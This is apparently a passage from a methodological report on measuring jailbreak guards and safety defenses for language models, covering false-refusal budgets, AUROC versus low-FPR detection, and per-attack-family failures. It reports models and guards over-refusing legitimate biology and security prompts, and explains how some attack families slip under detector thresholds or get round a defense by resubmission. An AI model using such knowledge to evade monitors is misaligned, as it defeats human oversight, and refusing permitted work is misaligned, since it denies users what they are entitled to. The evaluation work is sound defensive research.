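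The volunteers' ratings are limited evidence of mislabelling, because they judged whether a prompt was toxic, and a person can find a question distasteful and still think a chatbot should answer it. The volunteers also agreed with each other only moderately. XSTest prompts received an average toxicity rating of 17%, against 53% for OR-Bench, although the sample included only a few dozen XSTest prompts. *CourtGuard* (2026) attributes disputes over XSTest labels to ambiguity or overcautious judges rather than systematic mislabelling. XSTest is therefore the better choice for an evaluator who wants a hard set with defensible labels, but its 250 safe prompts are too few to show with 95% confidence that a defense stays within a 1% false-refusal budget, which takes at least 299 prompts.

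### When a benign log contains attacks

Chat logs have the opposite labelling problem, since some of the prompts counted as benign are really attacks. Even a few can raise the threshold substantially, because a good guard gives them high scores and the highest scores determine the threshold. At a false-refusal rate of 0.1% on 10,000 prompts, ten prompts should score above the threshold. If the log contains ten attacks, they can take several of those ten places and push the threshold higher.

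The table shows the effect on the strong guard when a share of the calibration prompts are attacks with typical attack scores.

| Attacks among the "benign" prompts | Attacks caught, 1% budget | Attacks caught, 0.1% budget |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 46% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 40% |
| 0.5% | 70% | 19% |
| 1% | 63% | 10% |

If 0.5% of the prompts labeled benign are harmful, the effect is small at a 1% false-positive budget, but at 0.1% the guard loses more than half of its detections. The actual false-positive rate also falls, to about 0.005%. Users then see fewer refusals than the operator intended, so complaints won't reveal the problem.

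This kind of error also distorts comparisons, because a better guard ranks the hidden attacks higher, which raises its threshold further. With clean labels and a 0.1% budget, the strong guard catches 46% of attacks and the weaker guard from the worked example catches 14%. When 0.5% of the prompts labeled benign are hidden attacks, they catch 19% and 10%, and the gap shrinks from 32 points to 9.

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove that outliers in the calibration data make a conformal threshold flag too few inputs, provided that outliers tend to score higher than normal data. They also compared ways to correct the threshold on tabular and image data, which pose the same statistical problem as prompts. On six image datasets, with 3% outliers in the calibration data and a target false-positive rate of 1%, the contaminated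 threshold gave a rate of only 0.5%. A threshold set on clean data caught about 1.5 times as many outliers as the contaminated one.

Deleting the highest-scoring 3% of images without looking at them overcorrected, removing normal images along with outliers and raising the FPR to 2.7%. Checking the 50 highest-scoring images and removing only the real outliers brought the FPR back to 1% and recovered nearly all of the lost detection. An operator can check prompts the same way, and reading 50 takes an afternoon at most.

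Guards differ in which prompts they score highest, so if reviewers check only one guard's top prompts, they fix labeling errors mainly for that guard. It is fairer to pool the top prompts from every guard, hide from reviewers which guard flagged each one, and use the corrected labels to evaluate all the guards.

Reviewers will not always agree on whether a prompt is benign. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), human annotators agreed with only 72.5% of the original labels in WildGuardMix, a collection that includes many adversarial prompts. They changed 15.2% of the prompts from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Ordinary traffic should contain far fewer disputed prompts, but even a 1% dispute rate is ten times a 0.1% false-refusal budget. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) sorts such disagreements into mistakes, unclear policies and differences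 in values. A second reading can fix the mistakes, but the other two require the operator to write down what the service should refuse, and two operators may reasonably write different rules.

Whether a prompt counts as benign can also depend on who sends it. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test with 144 harmless biology prompts that models should always answer. It also includes 149 prompts about research that someone could misuse, and models should refuse these for the public but answer them for verified researchers. Flagging those 149 prompts is therefore correct on a public chatbot but counts as a false positive on a service for vetted laboratories.

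### Averages that hide a profession or a language

Overall FPR is a weighted sum of the rates for each group,

FPR = w₁FPR₁ + w₂FPR₂ + …,

where each w is a group's share of benign traffic. If network defenders send 0.5% of the prompts and the guard flags all of them, they add only half a percentage point.

Anthropic's launch figure for Fable 5, under 5% of sessions, could be accurate even though the company blocked almost all biology queries, as long as few sessions involved biology. An anonymous test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, found the same unevenness with exam questions. Fable 5's safeguards blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology and 9 of 15 in college chemistry, but none of 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. The test is small and describes the classifier at one moment, but the gap between biology and the three unblocked subjects is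 too large to be due to chance.

Models' own refusals also vary by task. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2,390 legitimate prompts from a competition in which students defend computer networks against professional attackers. Models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall, but the rate was 43.8% for system hardening (making a computer harder to break into), 34.3% for malware analysis and zero for reading logs. Even a refusal rate for cybersecurity professionals alone can therefore hide large differences between tasks.

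The three models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorization, for instance by stating that the user was on the defending team, and 11.6% of prompts that didn't. Removing the statement from refused prompts and resubmitting them lowered the refusal rate. The models date from 2024, and the researchers counted vague answers as refusals, so these rates may not apply to current systems. The study still gives a reason to collect specialists' prompts as they write them, including the explanations they add.

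Guards have similar problems in biology. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports that four open guards each refused between 11 and 22 of 40 legitimate research tasks.

Specialist prompt sets need careful labels because real research is often close to the boundary between benign and harmful requests. To address this, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) built *RefusalBench* from 47 groups of three prompts. Each group poses the same protein-design task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a more dangerous organism, and one from a tightly regulated pathogen or toxin. Refusal rates over all 141 prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across 19 models, but these rates include refusals that many people would want, so a false-refusal rate should use only the 47 prompts about harmless proteins.

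Language can matter as much as profession. If a guard's training data uses other languages mainly to disguise attacks, the guard may learn to treat those languages as a sign of an attack. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard trained on both safe and unsafe prompts in 46 languages to avoid this. In *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), which tests a guard for Bangla, three guarded models each refused 73.3% of the allowed prompts in dialect or colloquial wording. That is about 11 of 15 prompts, a large enough sample to reveal a problem but too small to measure it precisely.

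A gap in false-refusal rates between groups may come from the test prompts instead of the guard. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) examined hate-speech classifiers. One wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% for any other group. When the researchers compared identical sentences that differed only in the group named, the excess shrank to 3.6 points. Most of the original errors involved reclaimed slurs, which appeared in the test for only some groups. Matched sentences help find the cause of a gap. But if members of a group use those words, the guard will flag their prompts more often whatever the cause, and those flags should count toward the false-refusal budget.

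### Matching on traffic and reporting the rest separately

When comparing guards, the most defensible choice is to set every threshold on a sample of the traffic they will screen and check the highest-scoring prompts by hand. The evaluator then keeps these thresholds fixed and reports the FPR on hard and specialist sets beside the detection rate. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) follows the second step, fixing each probe's threshold on other data and separately reporting the share of XSTest's 250 safe prompts that the probe flags.

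This procedure would have avoided the errors described above. Setting thresholds on traffic removes the false lead that MTK gained from Dolly, and reporting XSTest separately shows the refusals that RPO's near-perfect record on ordinary items hid. Separate rates, unlike a single average, also let readers calculate the FPR for their own users. Suppose a guard flags 0.5% of general prompts and 10% of biology prompts. A consumer chatbot with 2% biology traffic would have an FPR of 0.7%, and a university with 40% would have an FPR of 4.3%.

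The procedure has weaknesses too. Researchers without access to private traffic must substitute WildChat or ToxicChat, and Cunningham and colleagues found that even WildChat gave a different rate from production traffic. Past traffic also underrepresents users who left because an earlier guard blocked their requests. A developer can partly correct for this by inviting biologists or security engineers to submit the requests they would make if they expected an answer.

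Specialist sets are often too small to show that a guard rarely flags legitimate prompts. If a guard flags none of 40 legitimate biology tasks, its true false-refusal rate could still be as high as 7%. If it flags none of 15 questions, the rate could be as high as 18%. Such sets can reveal that a guard flags too many of a profession's legitimate prompts, but it takes hundreds of prompts to show that it flags few.

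Even with separate reporting, evaluators must decide how many false refusals to accept for each group. Suppose two guards both flag 1% of traffic. One catches 80% of attacks and flags 40% of chemists' prompts, and the other catches 75% and flags 3%. The first wins if the guards are matched only on traffic, perhaps because it flags chemistry in general. An evaluator who considers 40% unacceptable should set a limit for chemists' prompts before seeing the attack results, then choose the guard that catches the most attacks within both limits. Sharma and colleagues set a similar separate limit for OR-Bench.

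The ceiling on a hard set should be looser than the traffic budget, because a strict one would again let rare prompts with disputed labels determine the threshold. How much looser depends on how many of the labels reviewers would defend. If reviewers think 10% of a hard set deserves refusal, a 1% ceiling on the whole set requires the guard to answer most of the prompts they think it should refuse.

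## Should results be given as a curve, an area or a detection rate at one budget?

A threshold set to meet a false-refusal budget gives a single detection rate. Evaluators can also publish the whole ROC curve or the area under it (AUROC), and many papers on jailbreak detectors lead with AUROC. The choice can change which guard looks better, and by how much. *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, Meta's model card for a series of small guards, gives both the AUROC and the detection rate at one budget for English prompts.

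| Guard | AUROC | Attacks caught at an FPR of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.987 | 21.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller version | 0.995 | 88.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 0.998 | 97.5% |

The first Prompt Guard's AUROC is almost as high as its successors' and slightly higher than the 0.983 of the strong guard in the worked example. But at an FPR of 1%, the first Prompt Guard catches 21% of attacks, while the strong guard catches 75%. Meta attributes the second version's improvement to a new training objective, which makes the model reliably give its highest scores to prompts similar to known attacks.

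### What AUROC averages over

AUROC is the average detection rate over every possible FPR, from 0 to 100%:

AUROC = ∫₀¹ TPR(f) df.

AUROC weights every FPR equally, so half of the weight falls on FPRs above 50%, where the guard would flag most harmless prompts. FPRs up to 1% get only a hundredth of the weight, and they contribute 0.006 to the strong guard's AUROC of 0.983. A guard that caught no attacks at FPRs below 1% and all of them at higher FPRs would have an AUROC of 0.99, which is better than the strong guard's, but it would be useless to an operator with a budget of 0.5%.

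### Measuring only the low end

Partial AUROC is the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen FPR cap, α. Dividing it by α gives the average detection rate over all budgets up to α. For the strong guard with a 1% cap, this average is 63%, lower than the 75% detection rate at the cap because it includes stricter budgets, where the guard detects fewer jailbreaks.

Some papers use a different scale, which Donna McClish proposed in 1989. According to *omicsNPC*, a paper on gene data, this scale gives a partial area the same interpretation as a full AUROC. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect guard scores 1. The strong guard scores 0.81 instead of 0.63, so a reader needs to know which scale a paper uses. The area also depends on the cap. With a cap of 5%, four-fifths of the weight falls on budgets between 1% and 5%, which is little help to an operator who can allow only 0.1%.

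Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, optimised a monitor for the area under the ROC curve below an FPR of 10% instead of the full area. The monitor predicts whether a model will refuse a request. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a 10% budget it detected 81.1% of refusals instead of 77.8%, with fewer false alarms. A version aimed at a 5% budget did worse than the original, detecting 57.4% instead of 71.9%. Gao had already seen the test results and calls the experiment exploratory. The experiment shows that AUROC and detection at a budget can move in opposite directions, but not that optimising a partial area reliably produces a better guard.

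A logarithmic FPR axis shows the whole curve and makes the low end visible. The range from 0.1% to 1% takes up less than a hundredth of the width of a linear axis, but a quarter of a logarithmic axis that runs from 0.01% to 100%. A logarithmic axis can also extend below the smallest rate the data can measure. With 1,000 benign prompts, the curve moves in steps of 0.1%, and everything to the left of 1% depends on the ten highest benign scores.

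### Where the low-FPR measure came from

Security researchers have long designed detectors around low false-positive rates. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, cite examples from spam filtering, malware, network intrusion and phishing, the earliest from 1998. They wanted the same standard for membership inference, where an attacker tries to tell whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Rezaei and Liu (2020), in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, had already complained that papers on these attacks left out their high false-alarm rates.

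Carlini and colleagues found that a simple, well-known attack with 60% accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members did no better than chance at any FPR below 20%. They recommended always publishing the full curve on logarithmic axes, with the detection rate at a fixed low FPR, such as 0.1%, as an optional summary. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) described a "growing consensus" that detection at a low FPR is a better measure than average accuracy.

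Their argument only partly applies to guards. A membership attack can succeed with a low detection rate, because exposing even a few people with certainty breaches their privacy. A guard that catches only a few attacks has mostly failed. But the objection to averaging over unacceptable error rates is just as strong for guards, since harmless requests far outnumber attacks.

Some papers on jailbreak detection now report low-FPR results as well. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares detectors for models that read both images and text. At an FPR of 1%, most existing detectors caught very few attacks, and many caught none. GradSafe and HiddenDetect did better, but their results varied by attack set. GradSafe did well on one set and badly on two others, and HiddenDetect did the opposite.

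### Twelve attack families at 1% and 5%

Tehabsim and colleagues give the most detailed low-FPR results for detectors that use a model's internal state. The table shows average detection over their twelve attack families on Llama-3, with thresholds set on ToxicChat.

| Detector | Mean AUROC | Attacks caught, 1% budget | Attacks caught, 5% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 17.4% | 74.2% |
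| GradSafe | 0.947 | 20.0% | 64.6% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 41.6% | 68.3% |
| Windowed perplexity | 0.595 | 16.0% | 23.3% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 1.2% | 8.5% |

At the 1% budget, the linear probe reached an average detection rate of 41.6%, the highest for any of the four internal detectors on any of the four models. MTK had the highest mean AUROC, 0.962, but missed more than four in five attacks at the same budget.

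The averages combine very different results. The next table gives MTK's results for five of the families on Llama-2, where it flagged 5.4% of fresh ToxicChat prompts. The third column shows what one would expect from the AUROC if scores followed the bell curves of the worked example, for which

TPR = Φ(√2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC) + Φ⁻¹(FPR)).

| Attack family | AUROC | Expected detection | Actual detection |
|---|---|---|---|
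| AutoDAN | 0.969 | 85% | 94% |
| SAA | 0.942 | 73% | 11% |
| PAIR | 0.936 | 71% | 77% |
| Zulu | 0.902 | 59% | 3% |
| JailJudge | 0.895 | 57% | 55% |

The formula works tolerably for three families and fails badly for SAA and Zulu. SAA had a slightly higher AUROC than PAIR, but MTK caught seven times as many PAIR prompts as SAA prompts. The gap between AUROC and detection rate for SAA was even wider on Llama-3, where the AUROC was 0.918 and the detection rate was 0.2%, or one prompt in 500.

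MTK is not unusual in this. Tehabsim and colleagues looked for families of at least 50 prompts on which a detector had an AUROC of 0.85 or more but caught under 20% of the prompts at the 5% budget. They found at least one such family for 11 of the 16 pairs of internal detector and model, and for 9 when they left SAA out.

### How a high AUROC goes with almost no detection

For each attack, let u be the share of benign prompts that score higher than it does. An attack with u = 0 outscores every benign prompt, and one with u = 6% has 6% of benign prompts above it. If there are no ties, both measures follow from u:

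- AUROC = 1 − (the average of u over all attacks)
- TPR at an FPR of f = the share of attacks with u below f

AUROC therefore determines only the average of u, while the detection rate at a budget f is the share of attacks with u below f. MTK's AUROC of 0.942 for SAA on Llama-2 means u averages 5.8%. If u were near zero for 80% of the attacks and 29% for the other 20%, the AUROC would be the same, and the guard would catch 80% of the attacks at a 5% budget.

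The SAA prompts instead have nearly identical scores. In the earlier example of threshold uncertainty, their detection rate jumps from 11.4% to 100% as the FPR rises from 5.4% to 7.6%, so almost nine in ten of them have u in that range. A threshold just above this cluster of scores misses nearly all the attacks, and lowering it slightly catches them all. On Llama-3, u averages 8.2% but the threshold flagged only 3.2% of benign prompts, so the whole cluster lay below the threshold.

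The text that SAA prompts share seems to cause the clustering. On the 850 SAA prompts with different requests, detection rose from 11.2% to 93.5% when Tehabsim and colleagues removed that text. The AUROC rose only from 0.940 to 0.979, which a reader could easily take for a minor improvement.

The definition of u also shows how much detection an AUROC can guarantee. If u averages 1 − AUROC, the share of attacks with u of at least f cannot exceed (1 − AUROC)/f, so

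TPR at an FPR of f ≥ 1 − (1 − AUROC)/f.

An AUROC of 0.983 guarantees at least 66% detection at a 5% false-refusal budget but guarantees nothing at 1%. To guarantee any detection, the AUROC must be above 0.99 for a 1% budget and above 0.999 for a 0.1% budget. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 has an AUROC of 0.998, so it must catch at least 80% of the test attacks at a 1% budget. The first version of Prompt Guard, at 0.987, has no guaranteed minimum at that budget.

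### Curves that cross

On Llama-3, MTK leads the linear probe by 6 points at the 5% budget and trails it by 24 points at 1%, so their ROC curves must cross between those budgets. The two detectors flagged nearly the same share of fresh benign prompts (3.2% and 3.0% at the 5% budget, 0.6% and 0.4% at 1%), so a difference in strictness doesn't explain the reversal. The order also reverses on Mistral, where MTK leads by 60.8% to 50.6% at 5% and trails by 16.0% to 28.6% at 1%. The probe leads at both budgets on Llama-2, and MTK leads at both on Vicuna.

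When two curves cross, neither guard is better for every operator. *The Dinegentropy of Diagnostic Tests* (2020) notes that a larger area means a better medical test only if the curves do not cross. Guards with equal areas can also differ in how much they detect at a low FPR. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, shows two curves with the same area, one of which reaches a TPR of 80% at FPRs below 10% while the other reaches only 50%.

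Windowed perplexity is an extreme example. On Llama-2 its mean AUROC is 0.574, not much better than guessing, compared with 0.935 for MTK. Yet at the 1% budget it catches more attacks on average, 17.1% compared with 12.5%. It scores all the SAA prompts higher than almost any benign prompt, and SAA alone accounts for about half of its average detection rate. It scores many fluent attacks no higher than ordinary text, which greatly lowers its AUROC but doesn't change which prompts score highest.

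Tehabsim and colleagues say these results are "not a ranking of detectors". They adapted HiddenDetect and used their own version of GradSafe on every model except Llama-2, so a weak result for either may reflect those changes. The reversal between MTK and the linear probe involves neither of those detectors. It is good evidence that the detectors' order can depend on the budget, but weaker evidence about which of the two an operator should choose.

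### Ranking failures and threshold failures

A guard that misses an attack family may be unable to tell the attacks from harmless prompts, or it may score most of the attacks above most harmless prompts but below the few highest-scoring ones. Tehabsim and colleagues call the first a ranking failure and the second an operating-point failure, which is also known as a threshold failure.

HiddenDetect fails on SAA for Llama-3 because it ranks SAA prompts below most benign ones. Its AUROC is 0.090, so a typical SAA prompt scores below 91% of benign prompts, and a threshold low enough to catch it would also flag most benign prompts. The linear probe, at 0.586, is not much better than guessing on the same family. MTK fails on both Llama models because of where its threshold falls, and a somewhat larger false-refusal budget would let it catch most or all of the SAA prompts.

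MTK's threshold on Llama-2 was about where a 5% budget requires it to be, although the term "threshold failure" can suggest that someone chose the wrong one. To catch more attacks, the operator can accept more false refusals, send flagged prompts to a second check so that the first stage can have a higher FPR, or change the guard so that fewer benign prompts outscore the attacks.

Changing a guard to catch one attack family can reduce its detection of others. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious reference examples with prompts in the style of SAA, none of which appeared in the test, and reset the threshold to the same 5% budget. On Llama-3, SAA detection rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. Replacing the same examples with ordinary malicious prompts changed almost nothing. On Mistral, the SAA-style examples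 lowered detection from 43.8% to 32.4% for SAA and from 47.2% to 9.5% for the other families.

Sometimes the threshold is too strict. In another of Gao's tests, a monitor predicted whether an AI agent that had just read text containing planted instructions would carry them out. The monitor's AUROC was 0.92, but at a 5% budget it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent did so. It also flagged none of the 75 cases with safe attempts, so it used none of its budget. Two factors partly explain the gap between the AUROC and the detection rate. Gao set the threshold conservatively, using only 100 calibration cases. The AUROC also compares single attempts, whereas each case covered up to ten attempts and counted as flagged if any of them passed the threshold.

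### The case for AUROC

Baker, Bosch and colleagues (2024), in *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics*, defend AUROC against critics who wanted to abandon it for tasks such as predicting which students will drop out. They point out that its value doesn't depend on the proportion of positive cases, and that guessing always scores 0.5. That is an advantage over accuracy and F1, but a detection rate at a fixed FPR doesn't depend on the proportion of attacks either.

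Their argument about nearby thresholds is stronger. Real data varies, so a model that works across a range of thresholds is safer than one known to work at a single threshold. The SAA result on Llama-2 supports this, since the detection rate at an FPR of 5.4% doesn't show what the rate is at 7.6%, and a guard's FPR can drift that far after deployment. But a curve or a partial AUROC over the low range covers the nearby thresholds without including FPRs of 50%. Baker and colleagues themselves suggest partial AUROC when only some thresholds matter, and advise against relying on any single metric.

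AUROC also doesn't require choosing a budget, which helps researchers who are developing a guard and may not know who will deploy it or how many false refusals that operator can accept. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) notes that AUROC is the standard proxy because comparing the curves of many models at once is cumbersome. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) uses AUROC to check that a jailbreak judge's good results do not depend on the judge's chosen threshold. These uses are sensible because the results won't be used directly to refuse users.

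Small samples are another reason to calculate AUROC. It uses every score, whereas detection at a 1% budget depends heavily on the few highest-scoring benign prompts. If an evaluator tests the strong and weaker guards from the worked example on separate samples of 100 benign prompts and 100 attacks each, the expected gap in AUROC is more than three standard errors, while the gap in detection at 1% is only about two. *On Reliability of Efficient Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) also warns that reliable detection rates at low FPRs require many observations. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent benign cases, too few to certify a threshold for even a 10% budget, but the monitor's AUROC could still be measured, at 0.874.

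Lower noise helps only if AUROC ranks the guards in the order the operator cares about. Even with a million prompts, MTK would presumably have the higher AUROC on Llama-3, and the operator with a 1% budget would still be better off with the probe. Restricting the range does not always reduce statistical power. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* describes a comparison between a computer and radiologists reading mammograms. The full areas did not differ significantly (p = 0.21), but the areas restricted to detection rates above 90% did (p = 0.03).

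AUROC is most useful for diagnosis when an evaluator calculates it separately for each attack family. If a family has low detection and an AUROC near or below 0.5, moving the threshold will rarely help much, and the developer needs a better scoring method. If detection is low but the AUROC is 0.95, the developer should look at the benign prompts that score higher than the attacks.

### What a full report contains

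The main result should be the ROC curve for FPRs up to about 10%, plotted on a logarithmic axis that stops at the lowest FPR the benign sample is large enough to estimate. A table should then give detection rates at two or three FPR budgets that the evaluator chose in advance. Budgets of 5% and 1% allow comparison with earlier papers, and an evaluator with tens of thousands of benign prompts could add 0.1%. AUROC can go in another column.

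Each detection rate needs the realised FPR beside it. MTK's detection rate of 74.2% on Llama-3 is listed under a 5% budget, but the guard flagged only 3.2% of fresh benign prompts, so it would probably catch more at a true 5%. The realised FPR can also exceed the budget when a guard combines several scores. The detector in *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) flags a prompt if any of three signals passes its threshold. With each threshold set to flag 5% of benign prompts, the combination flags about 14%, so the paper also gives results with stricter thresholds that keep the combined rate to 5% or 10%.

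Intervals should reflect uncertainty from both the choice of threshold and the sample of attacks. *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark of systems that supervise language models, gives 95% intervals for detection and FPR, and widens the detection intervals where attack prompts share an underlying request. It also lists results by attack technique. Its average jailbreak detection rate covers every dataset, but its average FPR covers only the three that include benign prompts, so the averages need careful reading.

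Results by attack family should include the number of prompts in each. One of the twelve families that Tehabsim and colleagues tested has only 19 prompts. MTK's detection rate of 68.4% on Llama-3 therefore means it detected 13 of them, and the true rate could be from about 43% to 87%. Three of the twelve families come from the same method and differ only in which model wrote the prompts, so that method makes up a quarter of every average. A reader who cares about other attacks can recalculate the average from the separate rates.

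If a guard depends on stored examples or random choices, its results should cover several versions of it. MTK's developers released it with a particular random seed for each model, which determines the stored examples, among other things. Tehabsim and colleagues compared those seeds with 50 runs per model, and the released seed ranked first by mean AUROC on three models and second on the fourth. On Mistral, the released seed detected every SAA prompt at the 5% budget, but across the 50 runs the detection rate for the SAA family ranged from zero to 100%, with a median of 30%. The AUROC averaged over all families stayed fairly stable across those runs.

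## How can defenses without a threshold be compared?

Safety training, system prompts, input rewriting and changes to a model's activations produce no score, so the operator has no threshold to move. A model with a new system prompt has only one operating point, given by the share of harmless requests it refuses and the share of attacks it lets through. To compare it with a defense that has a different false-refusal rate, the evaluator has to find another setting for one of the defenses or calculate what a random mixture of two systems would achieve.

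### Settings that make a defense stricter

Activation steering has an obvious strength setting. It adds a vector v, associated with refusal, to the numbers h that the model computes at some layer:

h′ = h + λv.

Setting the steering coefficient λ to zero leaves the model's behavior unchanged, and larger values usually make it refuse more. An evaluator can run the same benign prompts at several values of λ and keep the values that meet the false-refusal budget.

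For safety training, the equivalent setting is the share of refusals in the training data, and each value requires training another model. In *ASGUARD*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) fine-tuned four open models on two data mixes, labeled 5/95 and 30/70, which appear to be the proportions of refusals and ordinary answers. They measured the attack success rate (ASR) on one attack family and the false-refusal rate on OR-Bench's hard subset. Each cell below gives the false-refusal rate, then the ASR.

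| Model | Original | 5/95 | 30/70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.9%, 42% | 50.8%, 21% | 80.3%, 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.9%, 51% | 38.8%, 47% | 98.5%, 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.5%, 38% | 89.0%, 0% | 94.9%, 0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 43.5%, 28% | 57.9%, 21% | 91.8%, 8% |

On Llama, each step increases refusals and reduces successful attacks. On Gemma, the second step raises the false-refusal rate by six points without stopping more attacks, because the 5/95 version already stops every attack in the test.

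Some input-rewriting defenses make several altered copies of a prompt, have the model answer each one, and take a vote. The number of copies the model refuses works as a coarse score. Suppose there are five copies, and the model independently refuses each one 20% of the time for a borderline harmless prompt and 60% of the time for an attack.

| Refused copies needed to refuse the prompt | Harmless prompts refused | Attacks stopped |
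|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 99% |
| 2 | 26% | 91% |
| 3 | 6% | 68% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 34% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 8% |

Adding copies while keeping a majority vote has a less predictable effect. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied defenses for vision-language models, which read both images and text, in *Blind, Not Weak*. Doubling the number of copies from five to ten in SemanticSmooth, a voting defense, lowered its average ASR over eleven attacks only from 23.5% to 22.0%.

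Even the wording of a prompt-based defense is a kind of setting. The same researchers built a preprocessor that instructs the model to restate each request in plain language for a guard. Three versions of the instructions, written to mean the same thing, gave false-refusal rates of 63.5%, 75.5% and 78.5%. A published result for a prompt-based defense is therefore one of many its developers could have obtained.

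Strength settings are harder to use than thresholds. Raising a guard's threshold can only reduce the number of flags, but a higher strength can make both error rates worse, as some changes to TERM did. An evaluator can also test every threshold from a guard's stored scores, but has to generate and judge all the answers again for each new strength. As with thresholds, an evaluator who tries many strengths has to correct for the number tried.

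### Thresholding a refusal token

A developer can also train a model to produce a score for its own refusals. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, put a marker at the start of every response in the fine-tuning data, one for refusals and another for ordinary answers. The model learned to predict the marker from the prompt and then write a matching response.

For each new prompt, the model assigns the refusal marker a probability p. If p is above a threshold T chosen by the operator, the software inserts the marker, and the model usually then refuses. The operator can set T on benign prompts, as with a guard, without further training. Jain and colleagues suggest choosing T to give a specified false-refusal rate.

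The tests used Llama-3 8B and CoCoNot, a dataset with 1,000 test queries that a model should refuse and 379 similar ones that it should answer. Changing T moved both rates over a wide range. When the training data included about one harmless lookalike for every ten refusals, the model reached better combinations of the two rates than one trained without the markers.

These results show that the method controls refusals, but not how well it resists jailbreaks. Safety is only one of CoCoNot's five categories, and the others include questions with missing information and requests the model can't fulfil. A jailbreak that makes a refusal less likely may also lower p, and then no reasonable threshold would catch it. The benign set is also small, so a 1% limit on false refusals allows only three of the 379 prompts above the threshold.

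The marker doesn't guarantee a refusal, so Jain and colleagues had a language model judge whether each response was a refusal. An evaluator who sets T should likewise measure the false-refusal rate on finished responses.

They also trained a version with a separate refusal marker for each category, which would let an operator be strict about dangerous requests and lenient about vague ones. This suits developers better than outside evaluators, who would have to train a different model to add the markers.

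### Moving the other defense

If only one of two defenses has a threshold, the evaluator can adjust it until both defenses have the same false-refusal rate. The system prompt that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested led their model to refuse 39 of 100 harmless prompts. To judge that system prompt, an evaluator could put a guard around the same model, lower the guard's threshold until the guarded system also refuses 39, and compare the attack success rates. If the guard stops more attacks, it is the better defense at that false-refusal rate.

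The result applies at a 39% false-refusal rate and provides little evidence about performance at a 5% limit. The precision of the match also depends on how many harmless prompts are tested. If a fixed defense refuses 5 of 100 harmless prompts, its true false-refusal rate could be anywhere from 1.6% to 11.3%. Testing both defenses on the same prompts cancels out some of this error.

A guard that only blocks requests can't be matched to a fixed defense that refuses fewer harmless requests than the undefended model, because no threshold removes the model's own refusals. In *Blind, Not Weak*, SemanticSmooth refused 24% of harmless prompts, while the undefended model refused 26%. SemanticSmooth also let slightly fewer attacks through, so it ranked above the undefended model without any matching.

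### Mixing two systems at random

Suppose neither defense has a usable setting. An undefended model refuses 2% of harmless requests and has an attack success rate (ASR) of 60%. With a defense, it refuses 10% and has an ASR of 20%. If the false-refusal budget is 5%, the defended model exceeds it and the undefended model leaves part of it unused.

Imagine a service that sends each request to the defended system with probability w and to the undefended one otherwise. Both of its error rates are weighted averages:

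false-refusal rate = (1 − w) × 2% + w × 10%

ASR = (1 − w) × 60% + w × 20%.

Setting the false-refusal rate to 5% gives w = 0.375 and an ASR of 45%. A rival defense that also refuses 5% of harmless requests is better than this random use of the first defense if the rival's ASR is 35%, and worse if it is 50%.

Loosening a good strength setting should work better than flipping a coin, because the setting should first stop refusing the prompts that look least suspicious, while the coin drops refusals regardless of the prompt. The mixture therefore usually underestimates how well the defense could do at the lower false-refusal rate.

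Random mixing helps compare the defenses in the plot from Dang and colleagues, which shows one point per defense. On Qwen2.5-7B, AdaSteer blocked 91.7% of attacks and refused 8.9% of harmless prompts, while Jailbreak Antidote blocked 69.6% and refused 6.8%. Suppose a random 76% of requests go to AdaSteer and the rest go to a model that answers everything. The mixture refuses 6.8% of harmless prompts and blocks 70% of attacks, about the same as Jailbreak Antidote. This suggests that if AdaSteer itself were properly adjusted to refuse less, it would block more attacks than Jailbreak Antidote at the same false-refusal rate.

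### Why not deploy the mixture?

An attacker who can resubmit a prompt will soon reach the undefended system. Suppose each system responds to a given prompt the same way every time, and every prompt that gets past the defended system also gets past the undefended one. In the example, 20% of attack prompts always work, and another 40% work whenever the undefended system answers, which happens on 62.5% of attempts. The ASR rises from 45% after one attempt to 54% after two and 58% after three, close to the 60% with no defense. Resubmitting the same prompts to the defended system alone would leave its ASR at 20%.

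Mixing is useful for comparing defenses, but it is a poor safeguard. Permanently assigning each account to one system would stop attackers from simply resubmitting prompts. However, 62.5% of attackers would then face no defense, and the others could open new accounts.

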